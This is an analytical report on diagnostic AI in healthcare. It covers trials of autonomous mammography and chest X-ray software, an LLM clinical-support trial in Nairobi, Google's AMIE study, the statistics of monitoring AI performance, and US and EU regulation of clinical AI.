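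These numbers suggest that radiologists could stop reading the scans that the software tags as normal. In the AI group, this would have avoided about a sixth of all recalls and missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. But nobody in the study worked this way. The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the study didn't follow the women up for interval cancers.

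### Results that no doctor reads

Researchers in Spain, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, tested a procedure in which AI software cleared about two-thirds of mammograms and radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this procedure found 15% more cancers than standard reading but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The additional recalls must have come from the third that radiologists read, since a cleared scan cannot lead to a recall.

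The trial included more than 31,000 women, and two radiologists also read every mammogram as usual, so they could still find a cancer that the software had missed. This was a sensible way to test an autonomous system before using it. The trial measured detection, recalls and workload, but it could not show what happens to radiologists' habits or to patients once that reading stops.

Oxipit's ChestLink, software that clears chest X-rays, is already on sale in Europe. It has European certification in Class IIb, a category for fairly high-risk devices. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit. The doctor who requested an X-ray would need some reason to doubt the software's report before asking a radiologist to read the image.

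How much work ChestLink saves depends on what share of normal films it clears and on how many of the films are normal. In a test with films from hospitals in the Copenhagen region, radiologists judged 429 films normal and the software cleared 120 of them (28%), according to AuntMinnie. That was 7.8% of all the films, because most showed some abnormality. In a Finnish test on 9,579 films from primary care, about half were normal, and the software correctly cleared 36.4% of those, or nearly 18% of all the films.

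The reported sensitivity in the Finnish test was 99.8%, which implies that the software wrongly cleared about ten of the roughly 4,900 abnormal films. Oxipit says on its website that none of the wrongly cleared films showed a critical finding. Both tests applied the software to films that radiologists had also read, so they measured accuracy and possible savings but not the health of patients whose films nobody checked.

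Oxipit has also claimed that its live pilots covered more than 500,000 chest X-rays with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. The claim of no errors means little unless radiologists later read the X-rays the AI had cleared.

IDx-DR, the diabetic eye screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018, also reports positive findings. It looks for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Patients who test positive should see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, while those who test negative go home until the next screening. Nobody therefore reviews the cases it misses, as with software that clears X-rays or mammograms. A positive result also helps only if the patient then sees the specialist, and sensitivity and specificity do not measure how often that happens.

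### An AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Nairobi

LLMs have had less independence in live care, and most studies of them have used simulated or tidied-up cases, as *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an LLM with ordinary patients. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and often has no senior colleague to ask.

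Penda's system, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the notes as the officer types them and comments automatically, showing a red alert for what looks like a serious mistake. The officer can follow, adapt or ignore the advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which the tool helped a clinician named Njeri recognise that a child needed a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri said that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

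*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), the first large study of the system, reports that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by physicians. Penda had actively encouraged its staff to use the tool, which the researchers considered necessary for the result.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by an expert panel, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

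After adjustment, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI (0.77 times the odds without it, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), although the raw failure rate was higher with AI. An imbalance between clinics may explain the difference. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and one clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If patients at that clinic were sicker, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference was statistically significant.

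The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible and might be worthwhile, since the LLM cost about four US cents per patient. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

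Reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate if the officer had used AI Consult (1.74 times the odds), and likewise the treatment plan. But they judged what the officer had written, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more complete notes. Care for specific conditions looked much the same in both groups, including antibiotics for fever and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. This suggests that at least part of the improvement in the ratings came from better notes rather than better care, although some of these comparisons had few patients.

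Having a second clinician examine the same patient can get around this problem. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this design at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Health workers drafted a plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and assessed both versions without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common conditions.

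Officers in the Nairobi trial were free to ignore the AI's advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, so it must have objected to many of the partial responses too.

Some officers may have had good reasons they did not write down, such as a patient who could not pay for a test. But the officers probably rejected a lot of correct advice, which may be one reason patients' health did not measurably improve. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven use of the system may have weakened its effect. Forcing officers to comply would also have been risky, because the panel rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

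No serious adverse event appeared to result from the AI, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The clinics already regularly audited their staff's work, so AI Consult might help more in places with weaker supervision. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, cautions that the results may not apply to richer countries, where the usual standard of care is higher.

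### An AI that interviews patients before a visit

Google's AMIE, which had previously talked only to actors, has now interviewed real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. The clinician made all care decisions.

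A physician watched every chat by screen sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons:

- a risk that the patient would harm themselves or somebody else;
- serious distress caused by the chat;
- a risk of medical harm from what AMIE said;
- a request from the patient to stop.

The supervisors stepped in to speak to the patient three times, once because AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come, but they never had to stop any of the 100 chats. This is reassuring but does not establish a low risk. If 3% of chats needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about 5% of the time.

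The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. During the chat, two patients turned out to have a different complaint from the one they had booked for, and the researchers had to exclude them for these reasons. Such patients would also turn up in ordinary use, and the AI would need a safe way to hand them over.

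Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians used each patient's medical record to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one for 90% of the 98 patients who went to their appointment. It was among the first three for 75% and at the top for 56%. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

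The clinicians in this comparison could examine the patient, and many had read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, so it does not compare AI alone with doctors alone. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgement of a clinician who might have seen AMIE's list. The physicians who settled the diagnoses did not see AMIE's answers, but they relied on what that clinician had written. If AMIE influenced the clinician, it would look more accurate than it was. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients than for those with a confirmed diagnosis, although that could also be because their cases were easier.

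Patients were satisfied with the chats and had a more favorable view of AI afterwards. Most clinicians found the summaries useful, but in 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the material before the visit. A clinic that relies on clinicians to catch AMIE's mistakes would have to give them time to read it.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the chats improved anyone's health or saved any time. A physician watched each chat, which took more of doctors' time than routine service would. That supervision made sense for a first test, but a clinic that supervised every patient's chat this way could not expect the AI to relieve a shortage of doctors.

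## How can people oversee a system whose individual answers they cannot improve?

Doctors who cannot tell which of an AI's answers are wrong may still be able to find out how often it is wrong, and for which kinds of patients. System-level oversight relies on these error rates. For common conditions, measuring them mostly requires good records. For conditions that are rare among the people tested, such as breast cancer in a screening programme, a hospital may need years of results to tell a real decline in performance from chance.

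A hospital that wanted to oversee its head-scan software in this way could take nine steps:

1. Test the software on the hospital's own past scans, using the best available reference standard.
2. Set the threshold at which it raises a flag.
3. List the cases that must go to a doctor without an answer from the AI, such as scans blurred by movement.
4. Run it silently on new patients, with its output hidden from the staff treating them.
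5. After launch, have radiologists reread a sample of scans.
6. Watch for changes in the patients, the scanners and the software itself.
7. Compare its accuracy between groups of patients and makes of scanner.
8. Investigate serious errors.
9. Name somebody who can switch it off, and agree in advance which findings would require that.

### Testing on local patients

The same software can do well on images from one type of machine and badly on images from another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme with three types of machine. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and a threshold of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity across the programme. At that threshold, the software missed 2 of the 62 cancers found by screening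 on Siemens machines but 12 of the 33 found on Philips machines. Cancers on Philips images had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on images from the other two types.

Lowering the threshold to 16 for the Philips machines reduced missed cancers from 12 to 8, still almost a quarter of the total. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. They simulated the software deciding alone, although its maker intends it to assist a radiologist. They also chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms, so the software would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

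A threshold affects workload as well as the number of missed cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, found that recalls fell by about a fifth in one programme that adopted AI and rose by about an eighth in another. The difference appeared to depend on each programme's threshold and how it settled disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

A silent run can reveal problems that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent run, when no infant's care depended on it. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between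 0.85 and 0.91.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did the same with Google's mammography software at 12 London sites. They had set the threshold using scans from about 2016. After two weeks of silent running in late 2023, the software was flagging far more women than the first human reader, so they raised the threshold:

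| Share of women flagged for recall | First human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met that target, but Service 2 was still well above it. One likely cause was a newer model of mammography machine. In the researchers' older data, the software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on that model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

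Some cases have to go to a doctor whatever the threshold. Google's software could not process mammograms of women with breast implants or sets with missing views, so the programme would still need a second human reader for those cases. A hospital may also send doctors the cases in which the software is uncertain, although the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians can draw the wrong conclusion when the software gives no answer.

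*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites earlier work that found no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial and wide variation in practice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service where staff used the results of a silent run to choose the software's settings and prepare the formal safety case. Other hospitals could copy that approach.

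### Why audits miss a decline when the disease is rare

Once the system is in use, the simplest check is for doctors to reread a random sample of cases. This works badly for a rare disease. If 6 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, a random sample of 100 women's scans contains 0.6 cancers on average, and more than half of such samples contain none.

Suppose the software's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Over 10,000 scans, which contain about 60 cancers, it would find 42 instead of 48. But the number it finds also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 3.1, so the fall of six is only about two standard deviations. A programme that raised the alarm at 42 or fewer would detect the decline only a little more than half the time. It would also raise the alarm about 4% of the time when nothing had changed.

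| Sample | Cancers | Found at 80% sensitivity | Found at 70% | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random scans | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 random scans | 60 | 48 | 42 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 random scans | 600 | 480 | 420 | 6.1 |
| A test set with 300 known cancers | 300 | 240 | 210 | 4.3 |

Rereading only the scans that the software has cleared is harder still. At 80% sensitivity, the software misses 12 of the 60 cancers, and these are spread among more than 9,000 cleared scans. A radiologist would have to reread about 800 scans, on average, for each missed cancer, and she might miss it too.

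The last row of the table shows the advantage of an enriched sample, in which disease is far more common than among ordinary patients. A hospital could keep a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses and rerun the software on them after every update. This tests the new software well, but it can't detect a problem with a new scanner, because the stored scans came from the old one. To detect scanner problems, radiologists could reread new scans with scores just below the threshold, where missed cancers are probably most common. They would also need to reread a smaller random sample, in case the software had given some cancers very low scores, as it did on the Philips machines.

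Hospitals can also pool their results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses simulation to study the feasibility of a shared service for monitoring radiology AI. In a federated system, each hospital keeps its patients' data and shares only summaries or calculations.

However, pooling can hide a fault at one hospital. If ten hospitals each scan 10,000 women and sensitivity falls to 70% at one of them, the group finds 474 cancers instead of 480, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts therefore have to break the results down by hospital and machine, which makes the samples small again.

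The same problem affects checks for fairness. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a programme needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of patients, which means 10,000 to 15,000 scans, to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points. Their older data covered 115,973 women but only 1,132 of mixed ethnicity, 21 of whom had cancer. If a group made up 2% of a programme that screened 50,000 women a year, the programme would need at least ten years to collect enough scans, and by then it would probably have replaced the software and the machines.

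### When the outcome comes late or never

The arithmetic above depends on the programme knowing about every cancer, but it may not find out about some for years. Kelly and colleagues followed women in the UK, which screens every three years, for 39 months. The screening at the start of that period found 876 of their 2,001 cancers. Another 336 appeared before the next screening, which found the remaining 789.

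The AI's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only the cancers found at the first screening and 54% when they also counted those found later. On the full count, the first human reader's sensitivity was 44%. Some of the later cancers were probably too small to see on the original scan or had not yet developed, so 54% probably understates the share of visible cancers that the AI found. A hospital that checked its results after a few months would have had only the 91% figure.

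The records become even more misleading when nobody else reads the scans that the software clears. Only the women it flags then have further tests, so every cancer recorded soon after screening is one it found, and its sensitivity calculated from those records would be 100%.

Cancer registries, which collect diagnoses from a whole region or country, can correct this later. Blum and colleagues linked their mammograms to a regional registry and identified 15 cancers diagnosed within a year of screening that the programme had counted as missed. The AI would have flagged 10 of them. Kelly and colleagues found that screening services' own databases could be missing interval cancers, so they used national figures to account for the missing cases. Many conditions have no registry. If software misses a small bleed and the patient later goes to a different hospital, the first hospital may never learn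 of the error.

A hospital can see some signs that a diagnostic system may be failing before diagnoses are confirmed. *Validation is not enough* discusses systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Confirmed diagnoses typically arrive days to weeks later. In the meantime, the hospital can track missing data, delays, how often the software raises an alert, and how quickly clinicians respond.

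These signs are useful for finding large faults. Kelly and colleagues could tell from the recall rate within two weeks that their threshold was wrong. But the rate varied so much from week to week that a slower change would have been hard to see. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% would barely change the recall rate. Software that normally flagged 500 of 10,000 women would still flag about 494.

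### Investigating errors and switching the software off

A single serious error can expose a fault long before the statistics do, if somebody reports it. Nash and colleagues warn that staff report few incidents involving medical devices, so a hospital that waits for reports will probably miss problems. The reports may also lack relevant details. In a letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (2025) pointed out that the agency's form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients.

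Investigators need to reconstruct what happened. For software that grades prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends recording the software version, the scanner, the AI's output and the pathologist's final diagnosis. It also recommends recording whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's output, and why. A hospital could use these records to estimate how often its doctors correct the AI and how often they wrongly override it.

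The version matters especially for devices that rely on another company's LLM, because the developer may update the LLM without the hospital knowing, and newer models do not always do better at the same task. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts with the developer.

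*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* calls for a named owner for monitoring and for "stop rules". A stop rule might suspend the software on a new scanner until the hospital has tested it there. Setting one for a decline in sensitivity is harder, because a rule strict enough to catch most real declines will also produce false alarms, and these harm patients if the software they shut off is more accurate than the doctors. The hospital also needs enough doctors to take over. A programme that had cut its radiologists' readings by 44%, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, would have to find doctors to do those readings at short notice.

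### How many hospitals test their AI?

The best figures come from a survey of US hospitals that the American Hospital Association carries out with government funding. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report the answers from hospitals that use predictive AI linked to their electronic records:

| Check | Did it for at least some models, 2024 | Did it for most or all models, 2024 | Did it for most or all models, 2023 |
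|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | Not asked |

The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports lower figures from a study of the 2023 data, in which 61% of hospitals tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. These are close to the figures for hospitals that tested most or all of their models, which probably explains why they are so much lower than the 82% and 74%. The study also found that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them.

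These percentages probably overstate how well hospitals oversee diagnostic AI. The survey covered tools that predict risks from patients' records and tools for billing and scheduling, but not software that reads scans. About half of the hospitals responded, and those that did reported on their own practice. Chang and colleagues do not report how many patients the hospitals tested or whether anyone acted on the results. For each kind of check, between 15% and 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did it.

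Nearly three-quarters of hospitals said more than one group was accountable for evaluation. Two-thirds named a committee for predictive AI, and 60% named heads of department. Several groups can catch more problems than one group can, but a hospital still needs to know which of them can switch the software off.

There seems to be no comparable survey of European hospitals, and descriptions of practice elsewhere are not encouraging. According to the FAMOS study, staff often monitor radiology AI manually and ad hoc, reacting to problems after they arise. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) found that local testing, checks for bias and later monitoring all varied considerably in their advisory on heart and stroke care.

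### Who should do the monitoring?

Hospitals mostly want developers to monitor the tools. The American Hospital Association argues that vendors must be accountable for the continuing reliability of their tools, because hospitals cannot see inside a "black box" well enough to find its flaws. It also says that many small and rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of them have not adopted it for this reason. It wants standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further checks, and a duty to keep users informed. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors rather than clinicians to do the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive.

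The same hospital association wants the FDA to exempt some decision support tools from these standards if a clinician independently reviews their recommendations. This exemption would rely on the clinician to catch errors, but the experiments with radiologists and GPT-4 give little reason to expect that, at least when the AI is more accurate than the clinician.

Device makers accept some monitoring but oppose a separate set of rules for AI. Their trade association, AdvaMed, argues in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* that existing quality rules are enough. These rules already require manufacturers to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. In a letter to the US health department, AdvaMed (2026) objected to "blanket recommendations for enhanced post-market oversight" in draft FDA guidance, arguing that the burden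 would outweigh the benefit to patients. It also asked the FDA to make more use of conditional approvals that come with duties after sale. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that AdvaMed still opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

AdvaMed's case is reasonable for low-risk products, since a hospital that spends time monitoring a scheduling tool has less time to monitor a tool that clears X-rays. The argument from existing rules is weaker for autonomous use, because complaints only help if somebody notices the mistake, and a patient whose scan was wrongly cleared may not know anything went wrong.

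A hospital can make diagnostic software less accurate by buying new equipment, even if the software is "locked", meaning that it does not change by itself after sale. Neither AI system in the mammography studies was learning from new patients, yet its performance depended heavily on the machine that took the images. These results count against the suggestion by another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, that locked software may not need special monitoring.

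Neither manufacturers nor hospitals can monitor the system alone. The manufacturer can combine results from many hospitals, which is the only practical way to detect a small decline in performance on a rare disease. The hospital knows when it has changed a scanner and has better access to what happened to the patient. It would be sensible for hospitals to supply outcomes and report changes, and for manufacturers to analyse the pooled results. Manufacturers would then be judging their own products, so Kelly and colleagues' call for independent monitoring platforms also makes sense.

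The dispute matters more if regulators ask for less evidence before sale. Covington reports that the FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Early patients would then bear more of the risk, and the arrangement would be safe only if monitoring could detect harm quickly, which it often could not do for a disease that takes years to reappear.

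Patients who wrote to the FDA raised a different concern. MedTech Dive quotes Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, as saying that AI errors can lead to extra visits, extra tests and confusion about care. Standard measures of performance rarely include these effects.

### What the individual patient loses

Even perfect monitoring would not prevent every mistake. Software that is supposed to find 95% of bleeds misses one in twenty when it is working as expected. Investigators who examine a miss may find no fault to repair. The hospital can truthfully tell the patient that the software misses fewer bleeds than its doctors would, but that doesn't give her a correct diagnosis or explain why hers was wrong.

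An audit can sometimes help patients the software has already misdiagnosed. If a hospital finds that the software does badly on images from one scanner, radiologists can reread them and call back anyone whose disease was missed. This works for a slow-growing tumour, but a bleed may kill or disable a patient within hours.

Individual patients therefore need protection that does not depend on the statistics. Nash and colleagues recommend labelling reports written by AI, letting patients opt out, and telling them how to get a radiologist's opinion. These measures help most when a patient or her doctor has a reason to doubt the result, for example if she grows drowsier after the software has cleared her head scan.

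## What does the law require a human to do?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that a doctor must check every diagnosis made by software. US law exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis for its advice, and state licensing laws reserve acts such as prescribing for licensed professionals. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to assign people who can override or stop the software. These rules mostly concern the information and powers a person has. Neither the US exemption nor the EU duty depends on evidence that the person makes the diagnoses more accurate.

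### When software escapes US device regulation

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a medical device. Companies can sell such software without the FDA's authorisation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on how the agency interprets the Act, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

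- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives support or recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on it when making a decision about a patient.

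Because of the first condition, software that reads head scans is always a device, however carefully a radiologist checks it. The exemption matters most for LLMs and other tools that work from text. The guidance includes dozens of examples, from which these five cases come:

| What the software does | Does the FDA regulate it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for a condition already diagnosed | No, if the doctor can review the basis | It meets all four conditions |
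| Gives a doctor one diagnosis, from symptoms and test results, when the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | Only one answer is clinically appropriate |
| Tells a bleed from a blocked artery on a brain scan | Yes | It analyses an image |
| Searches a patient's records for signs of stroke or sepsis and alerts staff | Yes | It gives a specific and urgent diagnosis |
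| Calculates an insulin dose for a patient | Yes | The user is not a health professional |

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that companies describe the software's purpose, the information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing data. One FDA example is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition because the company does not explain which parts of the record the tool uses, how independent the test data were, or what influenced each recommendation.

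The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It expects automation bias to be worse in an emergency for the same reason. The 2022 version of the guidance put this restriction under the third condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), moving it has not changed the FDA's overall approach, and the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as urgent. For the woman who may be bleeding after her fall, a tool that used only the radiologist's written report to recommend a drug would probably be a device too. One of the FDA's examples is very similar but involves a suspected stroke instead of a fall.

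A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still be unable to tell whether the recommendation is wrong. The FDA's list mostly concerns what the company discloses, and the agency expects companies only "in some cases" to test whether users understand the material. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that showing people an explanation does little to improve their decisions.

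Under the fourth condition, a company can claim the exemption only if it does not intend doctors to rely primarily on the software, even when relying on it would produce more correct diagnoses. The company therefore has a reason to present a very accurate system as only an aid, and to leave doctors formally in charge of diagnoses they may not be able to improve.

### How the FDA authorised a device that works without a specialist

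Software that does not qualify for the exemption can still work without a doctor reading each case if the FDA authorises it for that use. UPI (2018) reported that the FDA, when authorising the eye screening system IDx-DR, described it as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The company had to show that the system worked when ordinary clinic staff used it. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of the main study, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never taken images of the eye and received four hours of training. Among the 819 people with usable results, sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%, above the study's thresholds of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.9%, so the true figure could be slightly below the threshold.

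eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* (2026) lists the FDA's conditions for this class of device, which apply to the product and its instructions. The company must measure how much results vary between operators and cameras, provide a training programme and test whether the training works, and specify which changes to the device could affect safety. The label must warn that the software only screens for the named disease and that patients need follow-up care.

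A doctor has to order the device's use, and an operator has to take a clear picture, but no one has to check the diagnosis. Staff should refer patients with a positive result to an eye specialist immediately. If the software gives no result, staff should repeat the test or refer the patient.

The FDA treats devices that help detect skin cancer differently. In March 2026 it moved two types of these devices from Class III, the highest-risk category, to Class II, the same class as IDx-DR (FDA, 2026). Their new name describes them as "adjunctive" and for use by physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer. The FDA therefore eased the requirements for bringing them to market while making a trained doctor part of the device's definition. For both IDx-DR and the skin cancer devices, the human's role depends on the use the FDA has authorised, not on a general principle that a doctor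 must decide.

### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

An LLM that can discuss any symptom does not fit easily into a class defined by one disease and one type of user. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October 2026 on its discussion paper about generative AI. Bettelheim reported in November that the agency was still considering whether it needed a new framework.

The FDA proposes to judge risk on two scales, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One measures how independently the software acts, and the other how much harm would follow if somebody relied on a wrong answer. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation, describes four steps on the first scale:

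1. The software gives information, such as a risk score for heart disease.
2. It directs the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts entirely by itself.

Software that acts more independently is not always riskier overall. Software that advises a patient whether to seek emergency care for chest pain ranks as high-risk even though it only gives information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to judge its answers. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as mere information.

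The proposed competence test would begin with standard benchmarks covering, among other things, whether the software recognises an emergency, flags uncertainty and hands over to a clinician when it should. Sending too many or too few people to hospital would count against it. The company would then test the device in more realistic conditions, for example by using past records, running it silently, testing it in conversations with actors, asking clinicians to judge its answers or carrying out a prospective study. The FDA does not think every device would need a prospective study.

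For questions with no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the software with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters for software that may be better than doctors, because it can outperform the median clinician but can at best agree with the panel's consensus if that is the reference standard.

Existing US rules suit products that don't change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission when a change needs review. For generative AI, the FDA is considering whether companies could agree on some future changes with it in advance, and whether LLM developers could file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite. It has left open whether these options would need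 new legislation.

Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared software from UpDoc in which an LLM holds the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical content and a clinician supervises. This appears to conflict with MedTech Dive's report that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, unless UpDoc's software was not yet on sale. The clearance does not set a precedent for an LLM that diagnoses patients by itself.

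### Licences and state laws

The FDA regulates products, while the states decide who may practise medicine. An autonomous screening device can fit into this system because a licensed clinician orders the test and receives the result. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, which makes AI prescribing harder to fit in.

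Some states have also passed laws about how clinicians use AI. A 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients about its use. An Illinois law from the same year is stricter about psychotherapy, banning AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and requiring a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan it drafts. In California, clinics must tell patients when generative AI wrote a message containing clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it, but the law sets no standard for that review.

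Utah lets companies test AI that would otherwise conflict with these licensing laws. Under its "regulatory sandbox", state officials can waive particular laws for a company that offers a promising technology. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by four companies, Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

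Doctronic's chatbot, which launched in January 2026, renews prescriptions. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. The service excludes commonly abused drugs for pain and ADHD, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). In July, AP reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal but that the company expected to stop this soon.

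Margaret Busse, who heads the state department in charge, argues that automation could lower costs and give clinicians more time for complex cases. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, objects that a renewal is also a chance to notice new problems. His example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* is a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, which a clinician would have to recognise as a possible side effect. Deciding that a renewal is routine can therefore involve a diagnosis.

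The Nolla pilot involves diagnosis more directly, because the software grades the patient's acne before prescribing. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that the pilot will last one year and cover only mild to moderate acne. Withdrawing doctors' checks gradually is sensible, but the acne pilot will provide little evidence about diseases for which a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

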